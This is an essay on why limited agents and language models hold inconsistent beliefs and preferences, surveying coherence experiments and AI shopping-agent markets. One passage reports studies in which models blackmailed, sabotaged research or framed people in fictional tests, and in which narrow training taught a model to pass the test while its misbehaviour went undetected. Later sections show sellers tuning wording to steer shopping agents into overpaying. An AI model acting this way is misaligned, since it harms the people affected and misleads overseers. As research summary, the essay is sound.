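Thorstad makes a similar point about changing methods. One shopper occasionally thinks carefully about which cereal to buy, and buys it out of habit in between. Another uses the same quick rule every week and always buys the better-quality brand. If that brand's boxes slowly shrink and its price rises, the first shopper will eventually switch, perhaps contradicting the previous week's choice when neither cereal has changed since. The second shopper stays consistent but keeps choosing what has become the worse buy.

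These examples seem to conflict with a mathematical result. Under several standard measures of accuracy, moving inconsistent probabilities to the nearest consistent ones makes them more accurate whatever happens. For example, the agent in the party problem could lower its three probabilities from 1 to 2/3. Its error, measured as the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth, would then fall from 1 to 2/3 if one or two friends come, and from 3 to 4/3 if none or all of them come.

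Thorstad's explanation is that this result compares finished sets of beliefs and leaves out the work of forming them. A limited agent has to choose a method for reaching its judgments, and a method that guarantees consistency may do so by making the agent ignore useful information or never reconsider.

Thorstad illustrates the tradeoff with examples but doesn't measure how common it is, and some agents can avoid it with little effort. The car buyer could decide that each safety star is worth $800 and subtract the stars' total value from the price. The adjusted prices would be $15,800 for A, $16,600 for B and $17,000 for C, which gives a consistent and sensible ranking. Thorstad answers that limited agents often cannot consider all the relevant information every time. This answer is more convincing for a person who makes hundreds of small decisions a week than for a computer program that can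 score three cars in an instant.

Thorstad concludes that limited agents are not always required to be as consistent as they can be, but leaves open how much accuracy or decision quality is worth giving up for consistency. For the car buyer, that should depend partly on who is selling. The rule gives a reasonable choice between any two of the cars, and the cycle appears only when someone combines all three comparisons. A buyer who will see just two cars can safely use the rule, but one haggling with a dealer who has all three should rank them before agreeing to any swap.

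## Which inconsistencies does the training of language models leave in place?

The car buyer can rank all three cars together, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are rarely trained to compare their answers in this way. Training mostly scores each answer separately, so two answers can contradict each other without any added penalty.

### What training scores

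Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text. At each point the model gives every possible next word a probability. Training imposes a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 0.22 if the model gave that word 80%, and 1.61 if the model gave it 20%. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty as small as possible.

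The total penalty in training is a sum over separate predictions. It includes no comparison between the model's answer to a question in one document and its answer to the same question in another, so an inconsistency raises the penalty only if it makes some prediction less accurate. Developers then train the model by rewarding good answers, often one at a time. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, note that such rewards do not necessarily encourage a model to work through related questions together.

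### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy proves that accurate prediction can produce inconsistency. Suppose a model learns from two authors who write equally often. One always writes that coffee is good for the heart, and the other always writes that it is not. The first author uses a formal style 80% of the time and a casual style the rest of the time, and the second does the reverse.

The first author then wrote 80% of the formal texts. The most accurate prediction is an 80% chance that the text will call coffee good for the heart after a formal opening, and a 20% chance after a casual one. A trader who treats these predictions as prices can ask formally and sell the model, for 80p, a ticket that pays £1 if coffee is good for the heart, then ask casually and buy the ticket back for 20p. The trader keeps 60p whether or not coffee is good for the heart.

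In general, let ρ (rho) measure how strongly style goes with author, so that the first author writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the second with probability (1 − ρ)/2. The first author's share of the formal texts is:

*((1 + ρ)/2) ÷ ((1 + ρ)/2 + (1 − ρ)/2) = (1 + ρ)/2*

By the same reasoning, the first author's share of the casual texts is (1 − ρ)/2. The best predictor answers with these two shares, and the difference between them is ρ, or 0.6 in the example. This difference is the trader's guaranteed profit on each pair of tickets.

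This example goes further than the weak claim, because training pushes the model away from consistency. A model that answered 50% in both styles would be consistent, but its average penalty would be 0.69 per text, compared with 0.50 for the model that answers 80% and 20%. More text or a larger model would only bring the answers closer to 80% and 20%.

One objection is that style is evidence about the author, so a model that takes it into account makes no mistake. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that style is not evidence about coffee. The correct answer to a chatbot user's question is the same whatever wording or language the user chooses. The training penalty cannot reflect this, because it contains no information about which wordings users will treat as equivalent.

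The objection does show where the inconsistency comes from. The figures 80% and 20% are both correct as predictions of what each author would write, and they conflict only when somebody uses them as beliefs about coffee.

Dragonevskiy looked for the same pattern in four small models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The planned test measured how much a trader could make from related claims in a single question format. The median profit was under 5% of the stake for all four models, negligible by the criterion set in advance. A later analysis of the data compared answers to the same claim posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English. The average guaranteed profit across the two formats ranged from 2% to 15% of the stake.

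The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities. But on mountain heights and river lengths, a trader could typically make a profit of 43% to 48% by pairing a claim with its negation or a paraphrase. The maximum is 50%, so the model was often nearly certain of two things that could not both be right. This is consistent with the idea that wording matters most where a model knows least. Dragonevskiy cautions that finding a pattern afterwards does not test the theorem.

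### Forecasts that do not add up

Much larger models also contradict themselves when they answer related questions in separate conversations. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They asked 14 such questions, each in its own conversation, for 100 combinations of stock and date. They calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

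In one unusually inconsistent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%. At prices matching these probabilities, a trader who buys a ticket paying £1 on each of the first two and sells one on the third makes 3.3p for certain, or about 1.1p per ticket.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2p per £1 staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20p for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

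In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, adding "I had coffee this morning, by the way" to the question made the model's forecasts less consistent. Irrelevant details could increase the trader's profit about tenfold. Two of the most damaging were a note expressing optimism and another reporting a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut-feeling note would make forecasts inconsistent if it pulled every answer towards 70%, because an event and its opposite cannot both be that likely. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical every time Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question.

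Questions with closer logical links produced more inconsistency. When the forecasts covered two stocks, adding questions about both stocks together raised the trader's profit. But the inconsistency almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about one stock in the same conversation. This result fits well with Cherniak's explanation of human inconsistency, that people miss conflicts between beliefs they never have in mind together. The model could answer consistently when it saw all the questions together, but users normally ask one at a time.

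### Can a model be consistent without training for it?

Some of the newest models come close to being consistent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven on the law of total probability, which requires an overall probability to equal the average of the probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is.

In one question, a model reads conflicting reports about whether a textile plant will close. One of the reports comes from a newspaper that may be careful or careless. The correct chance that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be:

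*0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307*

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and checked whether the model's answers were consistent with each other. The table gives the gaps in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to find out how much of each gap came only from the wording.

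| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Reasoning per answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | None detected | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21, but could be zero | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11, but could be zero | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

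(Tokens are words or pieces of words. The persistent gap gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average.)

The two most consistent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Potash describes current models as having no special training for this kind of consistency, so these two probably became consistent by becoming accurate. Correct answers to related questions always agree, so training that rewards correct answers can remove an inconsistency without targeting it. Much inconsistency can therefore disappear without anyone exploiting it. This is compatible with the weak claim, because the wrong answers were still penalized individually.

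The remaining inconsistencies were mostly in the harder questions. The gaps were largest when a question described the odds in words and depended on several linked claims. When a question stated every probability and needed only a calculation, the gaps were close to zero for nearly every model. All seven models also passed the simplest check, giving the possible cases probabilities that typically added up to within 2 percentage points of 100%.

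Longer reasoning did not improve consistency. The two most consistent models reasoned the least, and when a model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more consistent. The inconsistencies also varied from question to question, so one fixed adjustment could not remove them.

A large gap was a good sign of error, since the models' direct answers were two to five times further from the truth on questions with large gaps than on questions with small ones. But the gap did not show which answer to change. When the gap was large, Gemini's direct answer was usually worse than the figure built up from the separate cases, whereas for Haiku and DeepSeek the reverse was usually true. The comparison used only 90 questions per model, so small differences between models mean little.

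Models can succeed once and then fail, even on easy questions that have correct answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

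Some of that fall would occur even if mistakes were random, because a model that gets 3% of its answers wrong at random gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The exam also measures reliability rather than contradiction, although a model that answers the same question differently on two attempts must be wrong at least once. Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models had improved significantly on the exam over the previous six months.

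### Preferences have no answer key

Accuracy can't make a model's values consistent in the same way, because many questions about values have no agreed answer. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar looked for contradictions by making one option steadily better. Suppose a model prefers protecting a small forest to building a museum, and prefers protecting a large forest to protecting a small one. It should then prefer protecting the large forest to building the museum. If it chooses the museum instead, its preferences form a cycle.

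Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed the comparison between a statement and an alternative if improving the statement never made the model choose it less often. The 16 set-ups (some models appeared twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning) passed an average of 59.5% of the comparisons, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed 80%. When the models chose directly between two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so they could recognise improvements that their choices against the fixed alternatives did not consistently reflect.

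This is a strict test, because a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 5% chance of a dip, 26% of comparisons would fail. The models generally favoured the better versions, so most failures probably came from isolated dips rather than random preferences.

Reasoning helped some models and some topics much more than others.

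| | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, life and species only | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4, religion only | 7% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 80% | 71% |

Size mattered less than one might expect, since Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are least consistent about religion and personal freedom because the people who wrote their training text disagree about these subjects. This would be the same two-author problem as in the coffee example, but applied to values. The explanation is plausible, but Ajayi and colleagues did not test it by changing the training text.

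Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in an earlier study, *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and found that larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were decided by a coin toss.

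The two results are compatible. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 usually differ a lot, so a model can rank them correctly even if its preferences are slightly unstable. The seven versions of a statement are much closer together, so the same instability can put two of them in the wrong order. Mazeika and colleagues also presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picked the first option would therefore look indifferent between the two outcomes, even though its answers contradicted each other.

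Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. Their preferences contained almost no cycles. But moving an investment to a different place in the list, or adding a third that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model favoured an investment. These effects changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

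A model that is nearly indifferent between options loses little by its own standards whichever it picks, so the inconsistencies that survived in this test were mostly ones that caused only small losses. Cycles were rare, but this does not show that losses had removed them, because nobody had trained these models by running money pumps on them. Ranking investments by return and risk is simple enough that a model could avoid cycles without ever having lost money on one.

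Models also vary in how reliably they repeat their stated opinions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) covers eight models and 119 positions. On average, the models disagreed with their own answers 13% of the time and with each other's answers 22% of the time. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with itself least often, at 5%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash most often, at 21%.

### Do these preferences affect what models do?

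An inconsistency in a model's preferences can put the model at a disadvantage only if those preferences affect its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first inferred each model's preferences from its choices, and a single ranking predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was sometimes high in the model's ranking and sometimes low.

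Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models that wrote the entries could do better work, since a direct appeal for a strong performance produced the better entry 77% of the time. They also did worse work when the prize would fund something harmful.

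A cycle in such a ranking would do no harm here, just as the economists' inconsistent beliefs about prostate cancer tests did none, so training on the work would not correct it.

However, Zhou and Ackerman measured effort, and the ranking may matter more for an agent that trades or shops, because it mainly has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

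### Training a model against a trader

If ordinary training does not compare a model's answers with each other, developers can add a penalty for inconsistency. Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on true-or-false facts and added a penalty equal to the profit of a trader who bet against pairs of its answers. The trader could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in the Russian and English formats.

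In the first experiment, this cut the typical profit from negations to about a hundredth of what it was in models trained on the facts alone. But in two of the four runs, the models stopped contradicting themselves at the cost of accuracy, and did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of failure. In one, the model assigned 50% to every statement. In the other, it gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts. A trader who bets only on contradictions makes no profit from either kind of model.

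The next experiment added a penalty for giving the wrong probability to claims whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs then met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The first three rows of the table show a trader's typical guaranteed profit per £1 staked.

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | With both penalties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 23.7p | 28.2p | 0.15p |
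| The same claim in two formats | 9.7p | 11.6p | 4.1p |
| Chains of comparisons (no penalty) | 0.4p | 2.0p | 0.15p |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Training on facts made the model much more accurate but slightly less consistent, and it increased the profit from chains of comparisons about fivefold. Accuracy improved because training scored it, while consistency had no score of its own.

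Another test separated the two penalties. With only the penalty for wrong probabilities, the profit from negations fell to 11.8p, because a model that gives a true claim a high probability and its negation a low one is also consistent. The profit across formats did not fall until Dragonevskiy added the trader. These experiments are good evidence for the weak claim, because factual feedback reduced one kind of inconsistency and left the other for the trader to correct.

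The results for chains of comparisons are harder to explain with the theory. If one tower is taller than a second and the second is taller than a third, the first must be taller than the third. A trader needs all three claims to exploit a mistake about this, and the trader in training only ever combined two. Dragonevskiy had predicted that a model trained against bets on two claims would not become more consistent on patterns involving three, but the model became more consistent on these chains in all ten runs.

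As predicted, the first experiment found no change beyond noise in another three-claim pattern, in which a statement says that two things are both true. Dragonevskiy suggests that the benefit depends more on the words used in training than on the number of claims. Training on pairs of claims that use "taller" may also help with sets of three that use it.

That counts against the strong claim, because an inconsistency became rarer even though nobody had punished it. But the effect was small. The chains were already almost consistent before training, with a profit of only 0.4p, so most of the improvement came from preventing the damage that training on facts would otherwise have done.

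What the model learned also carried over to new wording. Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, trained on negations that began "it is not the case that", and Dragonevskiy then tested it on "it is false that". The trader's profit was 0.5p, compared with 12.6p for a version that had not been trained against the trader. The profit was almost zero on the wording used in training, so a little of what the model had learned was specific to that phrase.

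A developer does not have to list every contradiction in advance. In one experiment, a small neural network replaced the trader and chose among four bets that could guarantee a profit and four decoys that could not, without labels to tell them apart. It learned to put 75% of its money on the real opportunities, up from about half at the start, and training against it worked about as well as training against the original trader.

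The model with 7 billion parameters was harder to train, and its results are harder to interpret. Training reduced the trader's profit from negations to zero, but one of the four runs got only 51% of facts right and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. The other two got 79% to 83% right. Four later runs with adjusted settings avoided the drop in accuracy. Even before this training, the model gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0% or 100% in a test that included claims about invented things, which it could know nothing about.

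A model that assigns a probability of 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation looks perfectly consistent, even if it is guessing. Part of the 7-billion-parameter model's apparent consistency therefore came from overconfidence, which a trader who looks only for contradictions cannot detect. Such overconfidence is not inevitable, since another of the models, SmolLM3, was confident mainly about real facts.

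One author ran all these training experiments, using small models and sentences built from templates. The leading models are far larger and may not respond in the same way. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the trader's profit as a reward for whole sets of answers, but did not train a model that way. They also found that GPT-OSS-120B was nearly consistent when it was given all the questions together, so another approach might be to train models to consider related questions before they answer.

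### Teaching the case or teaching the reason

How far a correction spreads may depend on what the training examples teach. The best evidence concerns misbehaviour rather than inconsistency. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's AI models from doing harm in fictional tests, where a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

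Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations very similar to those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. It mainly taught the model to pass that kind of test, which made the remaining problems harder to detect.

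Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The AI faced no dilemma itself and took no action. On the original test, this training worked as well as the best training on cases similar to the test, using 28 times less text. It also improved results on the separate audits. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

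The strong claim assumes that corrections do not spread, which was roughly true of the training on similar cases but false of the training on advice. Dragonevskiy's trader imposes a loss for each contradiction without giving a reason, yet the corrections still spread a little, to new phrases and to chains of comparisons. Neither Dragonevskiy nor Kutasov and colleagues tested whether explaining to a model why its answers must agree would make it more consistent on questions unlike any in its training.

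## What happens when AI agents are deployed where only some inconsistencies are exploited?

Language models still have some inconsistencies when training ends, and people have begun to let them spend money. A model does not normally change while people use it, so a bad purchase can lead to a correction only if the agent keeps a useful note, a later round of training penalises the mistake, a developer fixes it, or users leave for a better agent.

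The 2026 holiday season was the first in which shoppers could easily get an assistant that finds deals and completes purchases, such as Meta's Muse, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). Amazon blocks Muse, and most people who shop with AI still press the buy button themselves. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon's own service, Buy for Me, can order tens of millions of products from other companies.

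Nobody outside these companies can easily tell how much the agents buy. AI services sent 91% more visits to US shops on Cyber Monday than a year earlier, according to CBS News' *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time* (2026). But these visits are clicks on links, and Adobe, which collected the figures, did not give their share of all visits, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). Shopify counted 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as a year earlier. Even so, automated agents place far fewer orders than people do, according to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026), a German trade report.

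### Choices that depend on layout and wording

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where each page showed eight products in two rows of four. They made 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, placing the products at random and varying their prices, ratings and labels. They then asked three models to choose a product for a typical customer.

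All three models favoured the top row. Allouah and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a product added to its chance of selection. For Claude Sonnet 4, the result was:

*score = 1.224 (if in the top row) − 1.623 × ln(price) + other features*

The model is more likely to choose a product with a higher score. If a product moves to the top row and its price rises by a factor of *m*, its score stays the same when 1.623 × ln *m* = 1.224, so *m* is 2.13. Moving to the top row therefore offset slightly more than a doubling of the price. The equivalent factor was 1.91 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

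The effect of position on the models' choices largely remained when Allouah and colleagues told them to ignore position. Without that instruction, a model might reasonably guess that shops put their best products first, and favouring the top row would then not be inconsistent. But a model that follows the instruction should not change its choice when the same products swap places. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its bias from the bottom row to the top.

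Position matters much less when products are easy to compare. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products with the same rating and similar specifications. The first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price to price-sensitive models. When the products in Allouah and colleagues' shop differed only in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper one only 9% of the time. Like the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the models usually avoided a worse option when they could easily see that it was worse.

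Buecheler and colleagues also found an inconsistency in how models respond to wording. They described one pair of headphones with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which gives the same information. GPT-4o favoured the headphones with the first description until they cost 22% more. The figure was 7.6% for Claude Sonnet and zero for Llama-3.3-70B.

A seller could exploit this in a single purchase by listing identical headphones twice, at $130 with the sentence about returns and at $155 with the sentence about keeping them. The difference is 19%, so GPT-4o would probably choose the $155 listing more than half the time, and each time its user would pay $25 more for the same headphones.

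For GPT-4o, a recommendation from audio experts had a similar effect, offsetting a 20% higher price, but this doesn't reveal an inconsistency because a recommendation is some evidence of quality. The experiment did not follow models through successive versions, so it doesn't show whether developers later corrected the models' response to the sentence about returns. Llama's result shows that a model need not have this fault.

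### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) ran simulated markets at Microsoft in which AI agents bought meals or contractors' services from other AI agents. Each market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all of the customer's requirements.

Depending on the model and market, the agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. In the least extreme case, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third offer 13% of the time. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its price.

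Taking a good first offer is sensible if waiting has drawbacks, so this habit is not necessarily an inconsistency. But it was at least a failure to search in this case, because Bansal and colleagues had asked for the lowest price. An agent that pays $12 without waiting for a $10 offer never finds out that it overpaid by $2. The simulation could not show whether experience would correct the habit, because neither the agents nor the market learned from earlier results.

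### Losses that do not reach the agent

Suppose an agent buys a £30 lamp from the top row of a page when an equally good lamp in the bottom row costs £20. The user loses £10, while the agent loses nothing. The lamp works, so the user is unlikely to complain. If 1,000 users make the same purchase, they lose £10,000 in total. If 2% of them notice and a quarter of those report it, the developer receives five reports.

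An agent might learn from its own notes, but only if it records the right lesson and then follows it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, an employee questioned its 25% staff discount, since 99% of its customers were staff. According to Anthropic, the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It acted inconsistently with its own plan, and the employee's objection did not produce a lasting correction.

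The shop's other losses mostly had different causes. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking its costs, which was ignorance more than inconsistency. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. The shop's accounts would show the loss on the cubes, but not the $85 it could have made on the drinks.

Even a complete record of losses may not be enough. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 bought and sold repairs over 16 rounds. A customer's problem was equally likely to be big or small, and solving it was worth 10 points to the customer. A full repair cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem, while a basic repair cost 2 points and solved only small problems. Only the seller knew which repair the customer needed.

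In one version, sellers had to charge for the repair they actually provided. Here are two possible price lists, which have the same average price:

| Basic repair | Full repair | More profitable for the seller | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Neither | 5, if the seller is honest |
| 4 | 6 | Basic | 1, because the seller always provides the basic repair |

Staying at home is worth 1.6 points to the customer, which is more than choosing the second list. But the models playing customers responded to prices and not to the incentives those prices gave sellers. They kept a history of prices and results, and most learned to take part in the market as prices fell. Sellers continued to cheat unless Erlei and Meub had told them to care about others, and letting customers recognise a seller who had cheated them made little difference. The customers' error was a failure of strategic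 reasoning rather than an inconsistency, and 16 rounds of feedback did not correct it.

### Users who do not switch

Users could pressure developers by switching to a rival, but only if they know the rival is better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 employees for a week in December 2025. In the one market whose trades people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three experimental markets in parallel. In two of these, without telling participants, it gave each person a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

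The same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. On average, Opus sold items for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought them for $2.45 less, when the typical price was only $12. Yet people rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

Anthropic then showed participants their results from all four markets side by side, a comparison ordinary users would never see. Of the 28 people who had used each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 Haiku's. If each person had chosen by tossing a coin, 17 or more would have picked Opus about one time in six.

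Haiku's weakness was poor bargaining, not inconsistency, and the experiment was too short to include any correction. But users would probably find an inconsistency at least as hard to notice as poor bargaining. A developer who trained the next model on users' ratings would have the same problem, because ratings this similar give almost no indication of what to correct. If the ratings were high, training could even reinforce the choice of a £30 lamp over the £20 one.

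Logs can help if somebody adds the missing comparison, such as the price of the best alternative. Allouah and colleagues report that newer models make fewer simple shopping mistakes, but this may come from better training in general. None of these experiments traced an improvement to a shopper's loss.

### What developers fixed

Developers had more success with the office shop. For the shop's second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, made sure the agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and required it to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. These changes corrected the agent's habit of selling below cost, although the model had received no special training in running a shop.

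Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25% discount on a $4 snack costs the shop $1, while a refund costs it $4. Some of the giveaways had shifted to refunds and credits, which the shop's managers had not targeted.

Some fixes work outside the model. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a program that checks an agent's messages against the rules of a negotiation before the other side receives them. Results varied less with these checks. A developer could use the same approach to block any purchase that costs much more than an equivalent product, so that the agent would lose less money through its inconsistency, even though the inconsistency would remain.

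### One fault in every copy

Suppose a model has a fault that costs a user £10 in one purchase out of every million. Someone whose agent makes 100 purchases a year would encounter it once every 10,000 years on average, but if all copies of the model together make ten million purchases a day, it occurs ten times a day on average.

No user could learn about this fault from experience, but a company that pools records from every copy of the agent might find it. The company still needs a way to recognise a bad purchase. An automatic check that caught all ten of a day's bad purchases, but also wrongly flagged one good purchase in 10,000, would produce about 1,010 alerts, of which 1,000 would be false. A few employees could review them, and once they found the cause, they could repair every copy at once.

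The company can look for inconsistencies without waiting for losses. It can replay old purchases with the products in a different order, or with the same facts in different words, and see which choices change. This would find common inconsistencies quickly, but finding a fault that appears once in a million purchases would take millions of replays or a good guess about where to look.

Sellers can run the same tests for the opposite purpose. Buecheler and colleagues used 1,152 trials to measure how each piece of wording affected a model. They also scored nine sentences this way and retested the best, which could offset a price rise 13 percentage points larger than the average sentence could. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions without inventing features, the products' market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points. Guo and colleagues note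 that retailers already edit their websites to attract AI recommendations.

A trick that works on one copy of a model should work on the others. When Lichtenstein talked a student into losing 149 points, she first had to learn his preferences, which would not have helped her exploit anyone else. A seller can test a sentence on one copy of a shopping agent and then use it on the copies that shop for millions of customers.

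The number of past failures is therefore a poor guide to how often a fault will occur once someone looks for it. If a seller could trigger the £10 fault in 1% of the ten million daily purchases, it would occur 100,000 times a day instead of ten. Users would lose £1 million a day, which the company would probably notice. A more patient seller could take 10p each time and still make £10,000 a day, perhaps without any complaints.

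### Does a good record show that an agent is consistent?

A long record without failures can rule out frequent faults in similar situations. If a fault occurs in one purchase out of a million, the chance of seeing none in three million purchases is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000, or about 5%. After three million purchases without a fault, the true rate is probably lower than one in a million. This estimate applies to future purchases only if they resemble past ones, and an exploiter would try to make them different.

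An AI agent that shows little order bias in one setting may show much more in another, as GPT-4.1 did. In the simulated market, it chose almost evenly among three identical businesses whatever their order in the search results, but it often took the first offer. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, it strongly favoured products in the top row. A developer who had tested only the search results would have missed these biases.

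An agent's record can also improve because people stop testing it. Anthropic acknowledges that its shop gave fewer discounts partly because staff had grown tired of asking for them. It then gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* access to the agent, and they found new ways to get things free.

It would count against this inference if results reliably carried over from one setting to another, including settings chosen by hostile testers. Some evidence suggests they can. In a study by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o responded to most sentences about coffee machines much as it did to the same kinds of sentences about headphones. But both products are electrical goods, and the study presented them in the same format.

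### Are the remaining inconsistencies where nobody exploits them?

If losses drive correction, the inconsistencies that remain should mostly be ones that are rarely exploited, cost little or cause losses that nobody notices. The shopping experiments seem to fit this. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products more than 63% of the time when it was only 1% cheaper, but made far fewer mistakes when it was 10% cheaper. On a £20 product, missing the 1% discount costs 20p, while missing the 10% discount costs £2.

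However, a small difference in price is also harder to notice, so the same pattern would appear in a model that had never learned from losing money. A fair test would take two inconsistencies that are equally hard to spot, let losses from only one reach the developer, and see whether that one disappears faster. If both disappeared at the same rate, or if frequent, costly and visible inconsistencies lasted as long as hidden ones, that would be evidence against the inference.

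An auction run by Albayaydh and Zhao gives mixed evidence. As in Joan's auction, honest bids were best. Over 30 trials per model, one model bid honestly every time and the other only 3.3% of the time, though its bids were usually close. The item always went to the agent that valued it most, so the inconsistent bids never changed the winner and the second model had little reason to change them. But the first model bid perfectly even though near misses would have been just as harmless. A lack of punishment may therefore let an inconsistency survive, but it doesn't mean that there must be one.

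### When the surroundings change

The harm an inconsistency does may depend on the market. For example, an agent loses little by taking the first offer if every offer is about equally good. In Bansal and colleagues' larger restaurant market, giving agents 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers.

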